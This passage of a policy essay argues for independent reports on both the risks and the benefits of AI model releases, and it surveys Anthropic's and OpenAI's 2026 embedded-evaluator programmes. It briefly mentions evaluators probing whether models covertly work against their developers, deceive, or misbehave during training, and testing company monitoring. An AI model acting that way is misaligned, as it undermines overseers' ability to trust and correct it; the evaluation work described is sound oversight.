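A report on both risks and benefits is cheapest for the developer to produce, since the company already has most of the information. But the same people then judge how strong the evidence of danger must be, how much the product is worth, and whether to sell it. An outside reviewer could correct some of the resulting bias, provided the review also covers the benefits.

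Separate reports on risks and benefits would most closely match the EU's pair of committees for chemicals. A named person or body should make the decision and explain it in writing, so that nobody can assume the weighing was someone else's job. The EU's committees can take a year over a restriction, which would be far too slow for a developer that releases a new model every few months. Assessors could instead estimate the benefits of one kind of skill, such as finding software flaws, and update the estimate when a new model arrives.

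Comparing release options is often more useful than adding a general account of benefits. In the earlier three-option example, vetted access to a hacking model could prevent more harm than withholding it, and a report that assessed only general release would not have shown this. But such a comparison wouldn't include the value of a new cancer drug, and it could still overestimate how quickly defenders will repair software.

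A developer could first assess the risk of each option and commission a benefits report only when it might change the choice. Suppose general release would cause 25 more units of expected harm than vetted access. If a rough estimate puts its extra benefit between 40 and 100 units, general release is better anywhere in that range and a longer study is unnecessary. If the range is 10 to 60, the choice depends on whether the true benefit exceeds 25, and it is worth paying someone independent to find out. The rough estimate also needs an independent check, because the developer could otherwise choose a range that makes further study look pointless.

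### Who checks the companies' claims in 2026?

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently invited outside assessors to work inside their companies. They could provide the independent risk report in a two-report design.

Six people from METR have equipment, workspace and internal tools at Anthropic, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR can publish its findings without a veto from Anthropic. Anthropic can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, but it also decides which material falls into those categories.

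The arrangement has already produced a disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR doesn't sell the models, so it has less reason than Anthropic to interpret the threshold generously.

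Redactions limit what readers can check in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. When the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White declined to provide the missing material because it could help competitors speed up their own research, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

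METR was at least able to disclose that the redactions mattered, so readers know they are relying on METR's judgment, though they can't test it themselves.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four assessors with narrower assignments:

- Apollo Research, a safety research group, has a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they may publicly explain the limits on their work.
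- Goodfire will study models' internal workings to help OpenAI monitor and correct training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. It also plans to test the company's monitoring.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception.

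OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings. Transluce isn't taking payment for the pilot. Under terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

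OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics think the programme falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

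None of the assignments the two companies have described includes checking benefit claims. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) comes closest. It says embedded evaluators can give the public "a more informed account of benefits and risks", but the work it lists for Accenture, a consulting firm, is testing models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. A small part of that could pay for a serious study of what defenders and scientists gain from access.

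OpenAI's instructions to assessors also focus on safety. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wants them to examine its safety cases, structured arguments that it is managing a risk adequately. Assessors could find such an argument sound without learning whether the model's benefits justify the remaining risk.

People who already have access to a company's records could check some benefit claims. They could sample the software flaws a model found, see how many the maintainers repaired, and ask how many an older model would also have found. They would need help from economists or security teams to put a value on the repairs. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, and that proposal could include a separate budget for this work.

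Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that risk assessments may achieve little if they carry no weight in decisions. A second report, on benefits, would likewise be useless if nobody had to consider it.

### Are AI's benefits too speculative to weigh?

Some people would keep benefits out of these reports even if an independent author could assess them. They argue that nobody knows whether a particular model will help cure a disease, and that a hopeful guess shouldn't offset a possible catastrophe. The catastrophe might also be permanent, while a delayed medicine still helps later patients.

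Large claims about the benefits of a single release deserve distrust because another developer's model may soon provide the same benefits. If a rival's model would lead to the same medicine six months later, the first developer can take credit only for six months of earlier treatment. A benefits report should estimate that difference and give a range.

But many of the risks are speculative too, so anyone who excludes benefits because the numbers are uncertain would have to exclude those risks as well. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" and thinks it is hard to put a confident upper bound on the risk even for the next few months. The bird flu experts' risk estimates differed by a factor of millions, and Anthropic's high estimate of the danger from novel biological weapons was 400 times its low one.

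Applying the same rules of evidence to risks and benefits would be more consistent. Assessors would separate what they have measured from what they expect, show how far their estimates might be wrong, and compare each risk and benefit with what would happen if the developer waited. The decision-maker can still give permanent harm extra weight, but should do so openly.

A rough estimate of a model's benefits can sometimes be enough to decide whether to delay its release. Suppose a model would provide between 20 and 200 units of benefit a year, and one more month of work would give it better safeguards. Waiting would forgo between about 2 and 17 units of benefit. If the safeguards would reduce expected harm by at least 17 units, the developer should wait. If they would reduce it by less than 2, the delay isn't worth it. The developer needs a better estimate of the benefits only if the reduction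 falls between those figures.
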